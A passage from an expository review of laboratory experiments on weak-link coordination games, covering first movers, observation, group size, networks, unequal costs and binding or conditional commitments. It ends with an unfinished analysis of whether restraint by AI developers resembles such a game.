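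They reasoned that hesitant players who see only the group's minimum effort can't follow the few who raise their effort first. Those few don't know about each other either, and may give up before the rest are ready.

Groups were more likely to recover from low effort when players could see every choice. Brandts and Cooper had also expected, less confidently, that this would help successful groups keep their effort high when the payoffs got worse, because players could see that some of the others were still choosing high effort. It made no difference to those groups. Brandts and Cooper conclude that managers may do well to publicize even failed attempts to raise effort.

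Other results are less consistent. Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, count four earlier studies of showing every choice after the round. Two, including the one by Brandts and Cooper, found that it reduced coordination failure, and two found no benefit. One of the latter was van Huyck and colleagues' study of groups of 14 to 16, where a few high numbers in a long list of low ones would have given players little reason to hope for improvement. The Innsbruck groups of four, by contrast, improved more when they saw everyone's effort.

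### Watching the others choose

Deck and Nikiforakis let players watch one another during the round. They put 180 students at Chapman University in fixed groups of six, with ten groups in each of three versions. Each round lasted 60 seconds. Everyone started at effort 1 and could raise or lower it as often as they liked, but only their final effort counted. Depending on the version, players could watch all five others adjust their effort, only their two neighbors on a circle, or nobody. After each round, everyone saw all the final choices. The benefit-cost ratio was 2.5, slightly higher than under the standard payoffs.

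| What players saw during the round | Everyone | Two neighbors | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group minimum, all ten rounds | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Average group minimum, last five rounds | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Groups that settled on 7 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average earnings over ten rounds | $12.37 | $10.00 | $8.59 |

Watching everyone raised the group minimum compared with watching nobody (one-sided p = 0.017). The counts of groups that settled on 7 are less convincing by themselves, since chance could easily produce a difference between eight and five. Half of the groups that saw nothing during the round still reached 7, which is unusual for groups of six. Fixed groups, the better ratio and full information after each round may all have helped.

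One group's first four rounds show how seeing other players' choices can help. Within 11 seconds, five of the six players had raised their effort to 7. The sixth stayed at 1, and by the twentieth second many of the others had begun to lower theirs. The same thing happened in the next two rounds. In the fourth, the sixth player went up after 10 seconds, and the group stayed at 7 from then on. The five could invite the sixth to join them several times without losing much, because they could lower their effort again before the round ended.

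A first mover can't withdraw, so a failed attempt costs more. But followers can rely on the first mover's choice because it is final, whereas players can change an effort level shown on a screen until the last second. In both of the groups that failed even though members could watch everyone, one person seems to have caused the failure by lowering their effort shortly before time ran out.

### Seeing only part of the group

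The players who could watch only their neighbors did no better than those who saw nobody, although they wasted less effort. Deck and Nikiforakis had expected information to travel around the circle, since a neighbor's high effort should reflect what that neighbor sees on the other side. But a player who sees a neighbor at 7 can't tell whether the next person is also at 7 or the neighbor is trying to persuade that person to come up from 1.

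This uncertainty led to something like bank runs. In the fourth round, all six players in one group were at effort level 7 with three seconds to go. One of them lowered their effort, both neighbors reacted, and then the neighbors' neighbors did. Within those three seconds, four players dropped from 7 to 1. In the second half of the experiment, players dropped late from an agreed level above the minimum in eight of the ten groups where players saw only their neighbors, compared with two of the ten where they saw everyone.

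Each follower probably needs to know that the others have also seen the first mover's choice. A follower who sees a 7 but suspects that another follower missed it has reason to choose a lower number. Deck and Nikiforakis point to a similar result from an experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, in which earlier players left advice for later ones. The advice worked best when everyone received it and knew that everyone else had.

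A later experiment gives weaker evidence that seeing others' choices in real time helps. In *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2017) also let players change their effort freely during 60 seconds. Showing players everyone's choices raised average effort in this setting, but not when they chose round by round. The group minimum was also substantially higher than when players saw only the minimum, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players who saw only the minimum rarely managed to raise their effort together.

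In theory, a small doubt about what the first mover did can be as damaging as not seeing the move at all. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that slight noise in the observation removes the first mover's advantage. The same argument can be applied to a two-player weak-link game. Suppose both players expect effort 1, and the follower sees what looks like a 7. A follower who is certain that the first mover would choose 1 will treat the 7 as an observation error, and the best reply is still 1. The first mover then has no reason to try a 7, and all seven common effort levels are equilibria again. Real followers are unlikely to be certain enough to dismiss a nearly reliable observation. The argument is more worrying when the first mover's effort is hard to verify and followers already expect it to be low.

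## How do group size, order of play and unequal players change the effect?

At Kent and Nottingham, first movers led groups of four whose members all had the same costs and all depended on one another. Many real groups are larger, and some of their members find effort harder than others do or depend on people who don't depend on them. Each of these differences affects how much a first mover can raise the group's effort.

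### More followers

Without a leader, effort falls steeply as groups grow from two players to six. A first mover leaves each follower with one fewer choice to guess, which helps less in a larger group. In a group of four under the standard payoffs, if players decide independently, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 79 percent likely to do the same. Seeing a first mover choose 7 lowers that threshold to 71 percent for the remaining players. In a group of ten, it falls only from 93 to 92 percent, so a first mover there has to work almost entirely by changing what followers expect of one another. The first mover also takes a bigger risk in the larger group, since each of the nine followers has to be 93 percent likely to match.

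The Kent and Nottingham experiments didn't vary group size. The groups of six that did well with a first mover in the experiment by Sahin, Eckel and Komai had a much better benefit-cost ratio, so they don't show whether size matters either. The most direct evidence on size comes from *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001), in which leaders only talked. Pairs and groups of ten played a weak-link game, and after two or three rounds a randomly chosen member gave a short speech urging everyone to choose high effort.

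*The Economics of Effective Leadership* (Weber, 2015) reports that effort rose right after the leader's speech in both pairs and groups of ten, but group size soon mattered more than what the leader had said, and only the pairs went on to high effort. The speeches may have contributed little to the pairs' success, because fixed pairs usually reach high effort without one. It is also unclear whether the speech caused the brief rise in the groups of ten, since players often make a fresh attempt after any pause.

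The players blamed their leaders for what the size of the group had caused, an error that Weber and colleagues call an illusion of leadership. Just after the speeches, players rated the leaders of pairs and of large groups about equally. By the end, they rated the leaders of pairs almost 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale, although leaders had been assigned to the two kinds of group at random. In a second experiment, members of large groups voted more often to replace their leader, even though voting to do so cost them a little money. A large group whose first mover fails may likewise look for a better one when changing the group's size or the payoffs would do more good.

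Messages from a leader can work better than those speeches did. In the experiment on elected leaders by Brandts and colleagues, groups of five first played six rounds at a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2, which was meant to get them stuck at low effort. Some groups then got a leader who could write to all members over the next twelve rounds. These messages raised effort more than raising the ratio to 2 did, and elected leaders did better than leaders picked at random. With both an elected leader and the higher ratio, every group spent a long stretch at the highest effort. Elected leaders succeeded because they sent more of the messages that helped, not because followers paid more attention to the same words. These groups had five members instead of ten, and their leaders could send messages over twelve rounds instead of giving one speech, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

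### Growing a large group from a small one

If pairs succeed and large groups fail, one could start with a pair and add people slowly. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber tried this with groups that grew to twelve players. Each payoff was 40 cents lower than the standard one. The benefit-cost ratio was still 2, but a player who chose 7 now lost 30 cents if someone else chose 1.

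Two people played alone for several rounds. The others then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew from the start. In nine sessions, the newcomers had watched the group minimum in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three other sessions, they waited in another room and joined without knowing the group's record. Five more groups started with all twelve players.

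| | Started with twelve | Grown, newcomers knew the record | Grown, newcomers didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Groups at a minimum of 1, fourth round with twelve players | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Groups at a minimum of 5 or more in that round | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Players choosing 7 in that round | 5% | 30% | 0% |

When the twelfth player joined, three of the nine groups with informed newcomers still had a minimum of 7, and three others had fallen to 1. In earlier experiments without communication, no group of twelve had achieved a minimum of 7. With so few groups, the statistical evidence is modest. Counting each group once, the one-sided p-value is just under 0.1 for the comparison with groups that started with twelve players, and 0.07 for the comparison with groups that had uninformed newcomers. But a minimum of 7 is so rare in groups of twelve that three cases are hard to attribute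 to chance.

Growth seems to work by spreading out players' uncertainty about what others will choose. In a new group of twelve, each player has to guess what eleven strangers will do. In a growing group, the existing members have watched one another choose 7 for several rounds and are unsure only about the newcomer. The newcomer is joining people with a record of choosing 7. Like a first move, this record gives the newcomer reason to expect high choices, but it is weaker in one respect, because people who chose 7 in the last round can choose something else in this one.

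Everyone has to know the record. In each of the three sessions with uninformed newcomers, at least six of the ten people who joined chose less than 7 in their first round. The minimum was below 7 by the time the group had four members and at 1 by the time it had eight.

Even when newcomers were informed, adding one risked lowering the minimum. The minimum fell 34 times across all the grown groups, and 24 of those falls came in a round when somebody joined. Members of one group came to expect the minimum to drop by one whenever the group grew, and some lowered their effort in advance, which made the expectation come true. In a related experiment that Weber describes, four participants acted as managers and chose how fast to add people. All four added people too fast at first, and the minimum dropped. Two then started again more slowly and ended with groups of twelve at minimums of 6 and 7.

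None of this helps a group that is already large and stuck, as Weber points out, unless it can break up and start again. People can do something like that when they choose their own groups. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave and merge groups in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large, high-effort groups formed in most of their communities. They grew from small "seed" groups whose members kept their effort at the maximum even after an occasional low choice, and people who doubted them at first eventually joined in.

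### When dependence runs one way

In the usual weak-link game, each player's payoff depends on everybody else's effort. On a production line, however, a worker near the end suffers from mistakes made earlier, but a worker at the start loses nothing if someone further along is careless. In 2017, researchers at the University of New South Wales tested how much this difference matters, using what they call the network minimum game.

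Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and was paid according to that effort and the lowest effort among the people they depended on, themselves included. The benefit-cost ratio was 1.5. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and everyone saw all the choices after each round.

Groups of six played in four kinds of network, with ten groups in each. In the sparse one-way network, player 2 depended on player 1, player 3 on player 2, and so on up to player 6. In the dense one-way network, each player depended on everyone with a lower number. The other two networks were circular versions of these, with one added link that made player 1 depend on player 6.

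| Average effort in the last round | One-way | Circular |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| Dense | 6.72 | 2.08 |

In the dense network, one extra link made the difference between almost the highest effort and almost the lowest. The difference between the two sparse networks is less certain for groups of six (p = 0.057) but was clearer in groups of three and four. In two groups of twelve in a dense one-way network, all 24 players chose 7 in the last round.

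All the players in these groups chose simultaneously, so nobody led. Player 1 was first only in the sense of depending on nobody else. The results are about who depends on whom, and don't directly show whether a visible first move works.

The one-way groups did well because player 1 should choose 7 whatever the others did, since each step up earned three dollars and cost two. Player 2, who knew this, could safely choose 7 as well, and so could each player after that, which makes everyone choosing 7 the only equilibrium. The reasoning is similar when players choose one at a time and see all the earlier choices, but the first player in that game takes a risk, because the payoff still depends on everyone who comes later. In the one-way network, no player's payoff depends on anyone further up the line.

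Once player 1 depends on player 6, all seven common effort levels are equilibria again, and doubt about others' effort can spread round the circle. If player 3 lowers their effort, player 4 has reason to follow, then players 5, 6, 1 and 2, after which player 3 may go lower still. In a one-way network, a player's low choice hurts those further along, but not anyone that player depends on. In a dense circular network, each player belongs to many loops, and one low choice affects several people directly.

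Final effort showed no clear trend with group size, averaging between 4.1 and 4.9 in ordinary pairs and in sparse circular groups of three, four and six. This suggests that large groups usually fail because each member has to rely on so many others, not because of their size as such. If so, reorganizing the work so that each person relies on only one or two colleagues might help a large group more than a better first mover would.

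Another possible explanation, more relevant to first movers, is that player 1, who was almost certain to choose 7, served as a focal point for the rest. To test this, the researchers added a seventh player to the circular groups. This player's payoff depended on nobody else's choice, so they had every reason to choose 7. In some of these groups player 1's payoff depended on the new player's choice, and in the others nobody's did.

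| Average final effort of the original six | No added player | Player 1 depends on added player | Nobody depends on added player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse circular | 4.90 | 3.86 | 4.54 |
| Dense circular | 2.08 | 1.69 | 1.08 |

The added player didn't help, and effort was if anything slightly lower. So having one member who reliably chooses 7 isn't enough to raise a group's effort. This result doesn't rule out a visible first mover as a focal point, because the others could see the added player's choice only after the round. The added player also risked nothing by choosing 7, so the choice didn't show trust in the group.

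In an ordinary weak-link game with a first mover, the followers see the first mover's effort before choosing their own, but the first mover's payoff still depends on what they choose. If the payoffs were changed so that high effort was the first mover's best choice whatever the followers did, the first mover would no longer have a reason to hold back. The followers would still depend on one another, though, and could still choose low effort because they expected it from each other.

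### When effort costs some players more

In *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs* (2006; journal version 2007), Brandts, Cooper and Fatas expected that, when players differ, the one with the lowest cost of effort would be the natural person to go first. They had 320 students in Valencia play in 80 fixed groups of four, with efforts from 0 to 40. The average cost per unit of effort was 7 points in every group, but in most groups some members had higher costs than others.

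For the first ten rounds, each unit of the group minimum earned everyone 8 points, and nearly all the groups ended up at a minimum of zero. The bonus then rose to 14 points for the remaining twenty rounds. Each group with unequal costs had at least one member whose effort cost more than the 8-point bonus, so zero had been the only sensible choice for that person. Members of these groups had therefore not really lost trust in one another by the time the bonus rose.

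At the new bonus, a player with a cost of 1 needed only a 1 in 14 chance that the other three would all raise their effort for raising effort to pay off, while a player with a cost of 9 needed a 9 in 14 chance. Yet about 50 percent of the low-cost players raised their effort by at least two steps in the first round of the higher bonus, compared with 60 percent of the high-cost players.

The number of others in the group with the same cost mattered more. Of the players whose cost nobody shared, 45 percent jumped, compared with 50 percent of those who shared it with one other and 62 or 63 percent of those who shared it with two or three. The pattern also holds among players with identical costs. Of those with a cost of 9, 57 percent jumped when one other member had that cost and 68 percent when two did. Brandts and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to guess what others in the same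 position will do, or that they feel more loyalty to them.

Everyone chose simultaneously and saw the others' efforts only afterwards, so these players were not strictly first movers. But groups with more of them did better later. Ten rounds after the increase, the average minimum was 4 in groups where nobody had jumped, 8 where one had, 11 where two had, 24 where three had and 27 where all four had. One person willing to lead was rarely enough, as in the earlier bonus experiment in Barcelona and Cleveland.

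Cost began to matter after the first round. Players with high costs were slower to follow others who had chosen higher effort.

| Costs of the four players | Average minimum, rounds 11–20 | Average minimum, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| 1, 9, 9, 9 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| 5, 5, 9, 9 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 13 | 12.7 | 17.3 |

In the second row, the three players with a cost of 9 tended to jump to higher effort together, and the fourth, for whom effort was almost free, readily followed. In the last row, the three players with lower costs jumped, but the fourth had a cost of 13 against a bonus of 14 and tended to pull them back down. The differences between the rows are only weakly significant at the group level and mostly disappeared after a short pause in round 21. Still, they suggest that someone choosing a first mover should think less about who can lead at the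 lowest cost than about who will find it hardest to follow.

### When the group needs only enough effort in total

In a threshold game, a joint project succeeds once contributions add up to a target. A fundraising campaign with a target of a million dollars, for example, can succeed even if some of the people asked give nothing. One person can make up for another, whereas in a weak-link game nobody can make up for the player with the lowest effort.

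In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) used such a game to study when the member with the most to give should act. In Venice in 2023, 360 people played in groups of four. In every round, three members of each group had 48 tokens each and the fourth, the "star", had 76. They could put tokens into any of twelve projects, and a project succeeded if it received at least 132 tokens. No two members could reach that total, but any three could.

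Each token a member kept was worth 2 points. If a project succeeded, each token in it gave every member 1 point, and each member also got a bonus that depended on the project. Suppose the star and two of the others contribute 44 tokens each, and the bonus for ordinary members is 33. An ordinary member who contributed earns 173 points, compared with 96 if nobody contributes. The ordinary member who contributed nothing earns 261. A holdout in a threshold game can therefore earn more than everyone else while the project still succeeds, whereas a holdout in a weak-link game ruins the result for the whole group and gets only the safe payoff.

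The groups had to agree on a project as well as raise enough tokens. In half the groups, the three ordinary members shared one favorite project. In the others, three projects suited them equally well, which made it harder to settle on one. The star always preferred a different project.

| Rounds in which a project succeeded | Star first | All at once | Star last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members had three equal favorites | 76% | 48% | 63% |
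| Ordinary members had one favorite | 71% | 59% | 79% |

Having the star act first or last raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points on average. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the star should go first when the others have no obvious project to unite behind, because the first contribution shows them where to put their tokens. When they already have one, the star should go last and fill whatever gap remains. There is good evidence that divided groups do better when the star goes first than when everyone acts at once. The evidence on whether the star should go first or last is less certain, since there were only fifteen groups of each kind and the differences of 13 and 8 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

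Going first didn't reduce the star's earnings, unlike at Kent, where randomly chosen first movers who chose 7 earned less than the safe payoff. Stars gave about the same amount to successful projects whether they went first or last, and in both cases they earned more than when everyone acted at once. One unresponsive follower was much less of a threat to them than to the first movers at Kent, because the other two could still complete the project.

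The advice to go last doesn't carry over directly to a weak-link game, because the last player can't make up for others' low effort. But going last could still help, because a player who has seen all the other efforts no longer has to guess and earns most by matching the lowest. Take the Valencia group with costs of 5, 5, 5 and 13. When everyone chooses at once, the player with a cost of 13 should choose high effort only if each of the other three is about 98 percent likely to do so. If that player chose last, after seeing the others' choices, they wouldn't need that confidence. The other three could then treat the game as one among themselves, in which high effort is worthwhile if each of the other two is at least about 60 percent likely to choose it.

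The other players would still have to trust the last player to match them for a small reward. If all four chose 40, the last player would earn 240 points instead of the safe 200, while each of the others would earn 560. Some people might refuse because they resent the difference. None of these experiments put the most reluctant player last in a weak-link game, so it is not known whether the arrangement would work.

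## Do binding or conditional promises work better than an unconditional first move?

A first mover who chooses high effort risks having one follower choose low effort. A conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to choose high effort only if the others do too, avoids this risk, so in theory it is a much safer way to encourage high effort. In the laboratory, groups whose members could make joint binding commitments usually did better than groups whose members couldn't, but they still fell short of the highest effort.

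### Three promises to match

Suppose three players under the standard payoffs each make a binding promise to match the lowest effort of the other two. An outcome is consistent if everyone keeps their promise. Efforts of 4, 4 and 4 are consistent, but 7, 7 and 4 are not, because both players at 7 would have to come down to 4. The player with the highest effort must match the lowest of the other two, so the only consistent outcomes are the seven in which all three choose the same effort.

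In the worst of these outcomes, each player earns $0.70, the same as from choosing 1 outright. If one of the three refuses to promise and chooses 1, the other two also drop to 1 and lose nothing.

| | The other two go to 7 | One of the others chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Choose 7 unconditionally | $1.30 | $0.10 |
| Promise to match the lowest | $1.30 | $0.70 |

The promises protect the players, but they don't guarantee effort 7, because three players at effort 1 are also keeping their word. Suppose a computer carries out the promises. If it starts everyone at 7 and lowers anyone who has promised less, it lowers nobody, and all three make effort 7. If it starts everyone at 1 and raises only players whose promises require more, it raises nobody, and all three stay at 1. The players get the best outcome only if they, or whoever carries out the promises, choose it.

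An unconditional first mover doesn't solve this problem. If one player is bound to 7 and the other two promise to match the lowest effort, those two can both choose 1 without breaking their promises, and the first mover loses money. Ordering the promises solves it. If the second player promises to match the first, and the third promises to match the lower of the first two, a first player bound to 7 brings everyone to 7, but again loses 60 cents if either of the others won't promise.

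Slightly bolder promises would also work. Suppose two of the three promise to go one step above the lowest effort of the others, up to 7, and the third promises to match. They can all keep their promises only at 7, because at any lower level the two would have to be a step above the third, who would then have to catch up. If the third player chooses 1 regardless, the other two end up at 2 and earn $0.60, so each risks only ten cents. This follows from the payoffs, but no one in the experiments below tried it.

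### When matching is the best promise

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study how players could make such promises with smart contracts, which are blockchain code that nobody can change once it is in place. Each player writes a rule for responding to the others' efforts and deposits enough money to cover it. Another contract collects the rules, finds an outcome consistent with all of them, pays out the money and returns what is left over. Effort here is a sum of money, so the code can carry out the promises itself.

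If players can write any rule they like, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium in a game with four or more players, including very bad ones. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore look for rules that a cautious player might choose. In a weak-link game, only one rule meets their two requirements, which is to match the lowest effort of the others. The first requirement is that whenever all the others share a rule, the player should earn at least as much as by adopting that rule too. This means matching the others whenever they all choose the same effort. The second is that the player should respond in the same way to any two situations that offer the same payoffs. Only the lowest of the others' efforts affects the player's payoff, so the player must respond as if they had all chosen that effort.

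They prove a stronger result for games in which the highest effort is especially risky, meaning that a player who chooses it while someone else is one step below earns less than if everyone had chosen the lowest effort. In these games no rule ever does better than matching, as long as the others never promise less effort in return for more. The payoffs at Nottingham meet this condition, since a first mover who chose 40 got 180 points if the lowest follower chose 30, less than the 200 guaranteed by choosing the lowest effort.

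Under the standard payoffs, promising to match is safe but isn't always the most profitable promise. Suppose the only other player promises effort 6 in return for a 7 and effort 1 in return for anything less. A player who has promised to match ends up at 1 and earns $0.70, while one who simply chooses 7 earns $1.10.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard report no experiment, and their results assume that the contract enforces promises automatically and that effort can be measured. Without enforcement, a promise to match is cheap talk, and each player has to guess again what the others will choose. The temptation to cheat is weaker than in a linear public good game, but a player who wrongly trusts the others is back at $0.10. Measuring effort can also be difficult. A contract can verify a deposit of money, but not how carefully someone has built their part of a dike.

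The other assumption is that players judge a set of promises by the consistent outcome they like best. In a weak-link game they all like the same one best, but this is also true without promises, and large groups still sink to low effort. If players expect the worst consistent outcome, promising to match makes them neither better nor worse off, so they have no particular reason to do it. This problem looks easier to fix than enforcement. Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention an alternative in which players agree in advance on a rule for picking among the consistent outcomes. The players could have the contract always pick the highest.

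They conclude that such promises would in principle let any large group of strangers coordinate at the first attempt, but this is true only if every member takes part. At Nottingham, some followers chose zero whatever the first mover did. A conditional commitment would have removed the risk for followers who chose zero because they doubted the others, but anyone who chose it for a different reason would still have held the whole group at zero.

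### Promises that become binding by degrees

Players can also commit themselves gradually. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) analyse games in which players prepare their choices before a deadline. Each player can revise at random moments, and the latest choices take effect at the deadline. A choice announced early is close to cheap talk, because the player will probably be able to change it. It becomes more likely to be final as the deadline approaches.

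An example with two players who can choose only 1 or 7 under the standard payoffs shows why this can favour high effort. Just before the deadline, a player who gets a chance to revise should match the other, so neither leaves 7 while the other is there. Now suppose both are at 1 with more time left. A player who moves up to 7 gains 60 cents if the other gets a chance to follow, and loses at most 60 cents otherwise. Moving up therefore pays if the other is more likely than not to get that chance. With enough time left, staying at 1 throughout is no longer an equilibrium.

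With more players, the same argument applies to each in turn, though it takes longer for everyone to get a chance to follow. The players also have to see one another's announcements and revise at different times. If they could all revise only at the same time, each would again have to guess what the others would do.

Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested a weak-link game in which players communicated beforehand and gradually committed to what they said. Theory predicts only the highest effort under these rules. Players earned significantly more with gradual commitment, and groups came closer to the best outcome than with several kinds of nonbinding talk. Nonbinding talk is a fairly strong benchmark, because Agranov's survey of experiments, *Communication in Games*, finds that such "cheap talk" generally helps players coordinate in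 stag hunts and weak-link games, though less so in larger groups.

A player who raises their effort early under gradual commitment is much like a first mover, but may still be able to lower it again if nobody follows. A commitment that becomes binding before the deadline should also make last-second drops in effort rarer than they were in the groups Deck and Nikiforakis studied.

An early costly step can also make a player's intention believable without binding them to it. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, had more than 600 people play repeated stag hunts in pairs. At the start of each round, both players simultaneously decided whether to pay for an investment. Each investment raised both players' earnings from the risky action in that round and all later ones, but only when both took that action. A player who always meant to play safe would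 waste the money, because the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did. The investment therefore avoids Aumann's objection to cheap talk, that a player may promise the risky action whatever they intend to do.

Gill and colleagues find evidence that investing can signal an intention to take the risky action. But the investment also made that action more rewarding, so any improvement in coordination may not come from the signal alone. Both players also invested at the same time, so neither was a first mover.

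### Negotiating one number for everyone

A group can also negotiate a single minimum that binds every participant. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested this with 500 people in Munich. It used a linear public good game, so the results don't carry over directly to weak-link games, but the negotiating rule makes the lowest proposal decisive.

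Participants played five rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. In the main versions, the four players had different amounts of money and benefited differently from the public good. Before contributing, they chose whether to join a negotiation, exchanged public proposals for three minutes and then made commitments. In one version, each participant promised only their own contribution. In another, all participants had to agree on what each of them would contribute. In the third, each proposed a minimum contribution for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all participants.

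The common minimum gives a selfish player a reason to contribute more. Two of the four players got back 0.4 points for every point that anyone contributed. If one of them gives an extra point alone, that player loses 0.6 points. If all four give an extra point, the same player gets back 1.6 points and gains 0.6. Raising the lowest proposal raises everyone's contribution, and a high proposal carries no risk because no participant has to give more than the lowest proposal.

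The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the level that was best for the group.

| | Individual promises | List of contributions | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Promises not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Enforced, identical players | 41% | 58% | 57% |

When promises were binding and players differed, negotiating a common minimum nearly doubled contributions. Between 82 and 88 percent of players joined the negotiations under each of the three rules, so participation doesn't explain the difference. Groups negotiating a list agreed on one only 43 percent of the time. When all four players negotiated a common minimum, they committed to 96 percent of the best level.

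Enforcement added 31 percentage points under the common minimum, but only 11 with individual promises and 14 with lists. Even without enforcement, people who had negotiated a common minimum gave more than the others, although a purely selfish player would have given nothing.

The last row of the table is probably the best guide to weak-link experiments where all players have the same payoffs. When the players were identical, an equal split was the obvious list to agree on, and the common minimum had no advantage over the list. Both still did better than individual promises by about 16 points. This suggests that making promises depend on one another helps even when everybody knows which number to aim for, though by less than the 38 points in the first row.

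Schmidt and Ockenfels add that in real climate negotiations, some countries will always refuse an ambitious minimum, so it may be better to start with a club of willing ones. That makes sense for emissions, where every cut helps, but a club would achieve little in a weak-link game because the effort of players outside the club could still set the minimum for everyone.

### When every member has to consent

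Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, used a similar rule in an actual weak-link game. They had 272 people in Innsbruck play 20 rounds in fixed groups of eight. Half of the groups had the standard payoffs, and the other half had a riskier version in which anyone who chose more than the group minimum earned nothing. All groups played the first ten rounds in the ordinary way, and average effort fell. Half of the groups then continued as before, while the others could form an "institution".

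In each of these later rounds, players first said whether they wanted to join the institution. They then learned how many others wanted to join, and those who had said yes had to confirm. If any of them didn't, no institution formed in that round. If all confirmed, each member proposed an effort, and the computer set every member's effort to the lowest proposal. Outsiders chose their own effort without knowing the members' effort.

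If all eight players join the institution, a member can propose 7 without risk. A smaller institution removes only part of the risk. Under the standard payoffs, a player who chooses 7 in an ordinary group of eight needs each of the seven others to be about 91 percent likely to do the same. In an institution of six, a member who proposes 7 depends only on the two outsiders, and each needs to be only about 71 percent likely to choose 7.

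| | Standard payoffs | Riskier payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that could form an institution | 9 | 8 |
| Chances to form one (groups × rounds) | 90 | 80 |
| Institutions confirmed | 80 | 48 |
| Confirmed with all eight members | 41 | 45 |
| Average group minimum with all eight | 5.63 | 5.51 |

Institutions with all eight members got about three quarters of the way from effort 1 to effort 7, which is high for groups of this size. Members had nothing to lose by proposing 7, but in many rounds at least one proposed less. Caparrós and colleagues find that only a model in which players make fairly large errors can explain this. Because the lowest of the eight proposals binds everyone, one person's mistake is enough to hold the group back.

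Institutions with all eight members became rarer over the rounds under the standard payoffs but more common under the riskier ones. With the riskier payoffs, players confirmed no smaller institutions after round 13, and the average group minimum in the eight-member institutions was 6 from round 15 onwards. Players may have learned from the harsher penalty to insist that everyone join.

The results are weaker across all groups, including those that did not form an institution. Under the standard payoffs, both average effort and the group minimum were significantly higher in the last ten rounds when groups had the option to form one. Under the riskier payoffs they were also higher, but not significantly. One of the nine comparison groups had chosen 7 in all 20 rounds, and without it the difference in the group minimum becomes significant (p = 0.027). Excluding that group is a reasonable check,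 but the result is less convincing because the exclusion was made after the fact.

The option to form an institution stopped the decline in effort under both sets of payoffs, but it is less clear whether it also lifted groups back up. Under the standard payoffs, effort in round 20 did not differ significantly from effort in round 10, just before the option became available. Under the riskier payoffs, it was higher (p = 0.047). That is more than first movers achieved with the stuck groups at Nottingham, but the Innsbruck figures are averages over all groups, including some that weren't at the bottom.

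It is also somewhat surprising that groups of eight formed institutions so often. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025) reports that in public good games, institutions almost never form once groups grow from four people to eight or twelve. The difference may come from the payoffs. Someone who stays out of a public good institution can benefit from the members' contributions without contributing. In a weak-link game, an outsider who makes less effort than the members lowers everyone's reward, including their own.

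### Conditional commitments against first movers

Conditional commitments are safer than a first move but harder to arrange, because they require the others to make promises too and someone to enforce them.

None of these experiments compares a conditional commitment with a visible first mover. Avoyan and Ramos compare gradual commitment with talk, and Caparrós and colleagues compare groups that could form an institution with groups that couldn't. Schmidt and Ockenfels come closest, because the individual promises in their experiment were binding and unconditional, like a first move. But the players made those promises simultaneously, and they were playing a linear public goods game.

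Results from different experiments can be compared only roughly. At Kent, groups of four with a first mover had an average group minimum of 2.6 or 3.0, depending on how the first mover was chosen. In Innsbruck, groups of eight with the same payoffs averaged 5.63 when everyone had joined the institution. But everyone joined in fewer than half of the rounds, and those were probably the rounds in which players were already most willing to make a high effort.

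## Is restraint by AI developers a weak-link game?

The experiments described so far can guide AI developers only if the developers' payoffs resemble those in the laboratory. Some people argue that they do, because holding back on AI for the sake of safety pays only if every major developer does it. Effort then means holding back, and the first mover is the developer who visibly holds back before the others. (Writers on AI races often use "first mover" for whoever builds a powerful system first, which is almost the opposite.)

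The argument holds only if one developer who races destroys most of the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and a developer who races while all the others hold back gains nothing. If the first condition fails, restraint by some developers is useful even when others race. If the second fails, the game may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody raced.

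### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If all hold back, each gets 10. Anyone who races gets 4, and anyone who holds back while another races gets 1. If p is the chance that both of the others hold back, holding back gets 10p + (1 − p) on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 1/3. If the other two decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, each has to be at least 58 percent likely to do so. Once one developer has visibly held back, each of the remaining two is uncertain only about the other, and a chance of about 33 percent is enough.

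Now suppose a lone racer wins customers or power that its restrained rivals give up, and gets 12 instead of 4. A developer that races then gets 12 instead of 10 if both others hold back, and 4 instead of 1 if at least one of them races. Racing is best whatever the others do, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the weak-link experiments no longer apply. A first mover who holds back only gives each follower a chance to be the lone racer. The experiments on linear public goods would be a better guide, and in those, followers needed some motive other than money to contribute.

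The switch comes when the lone racer's payoff passes 10, but restraint becomes harder to sustain well before that.

| Lone racer's payoff | Chance needed that both others hold back | Needed from each of them | Needed from the other follower, after a first mover holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
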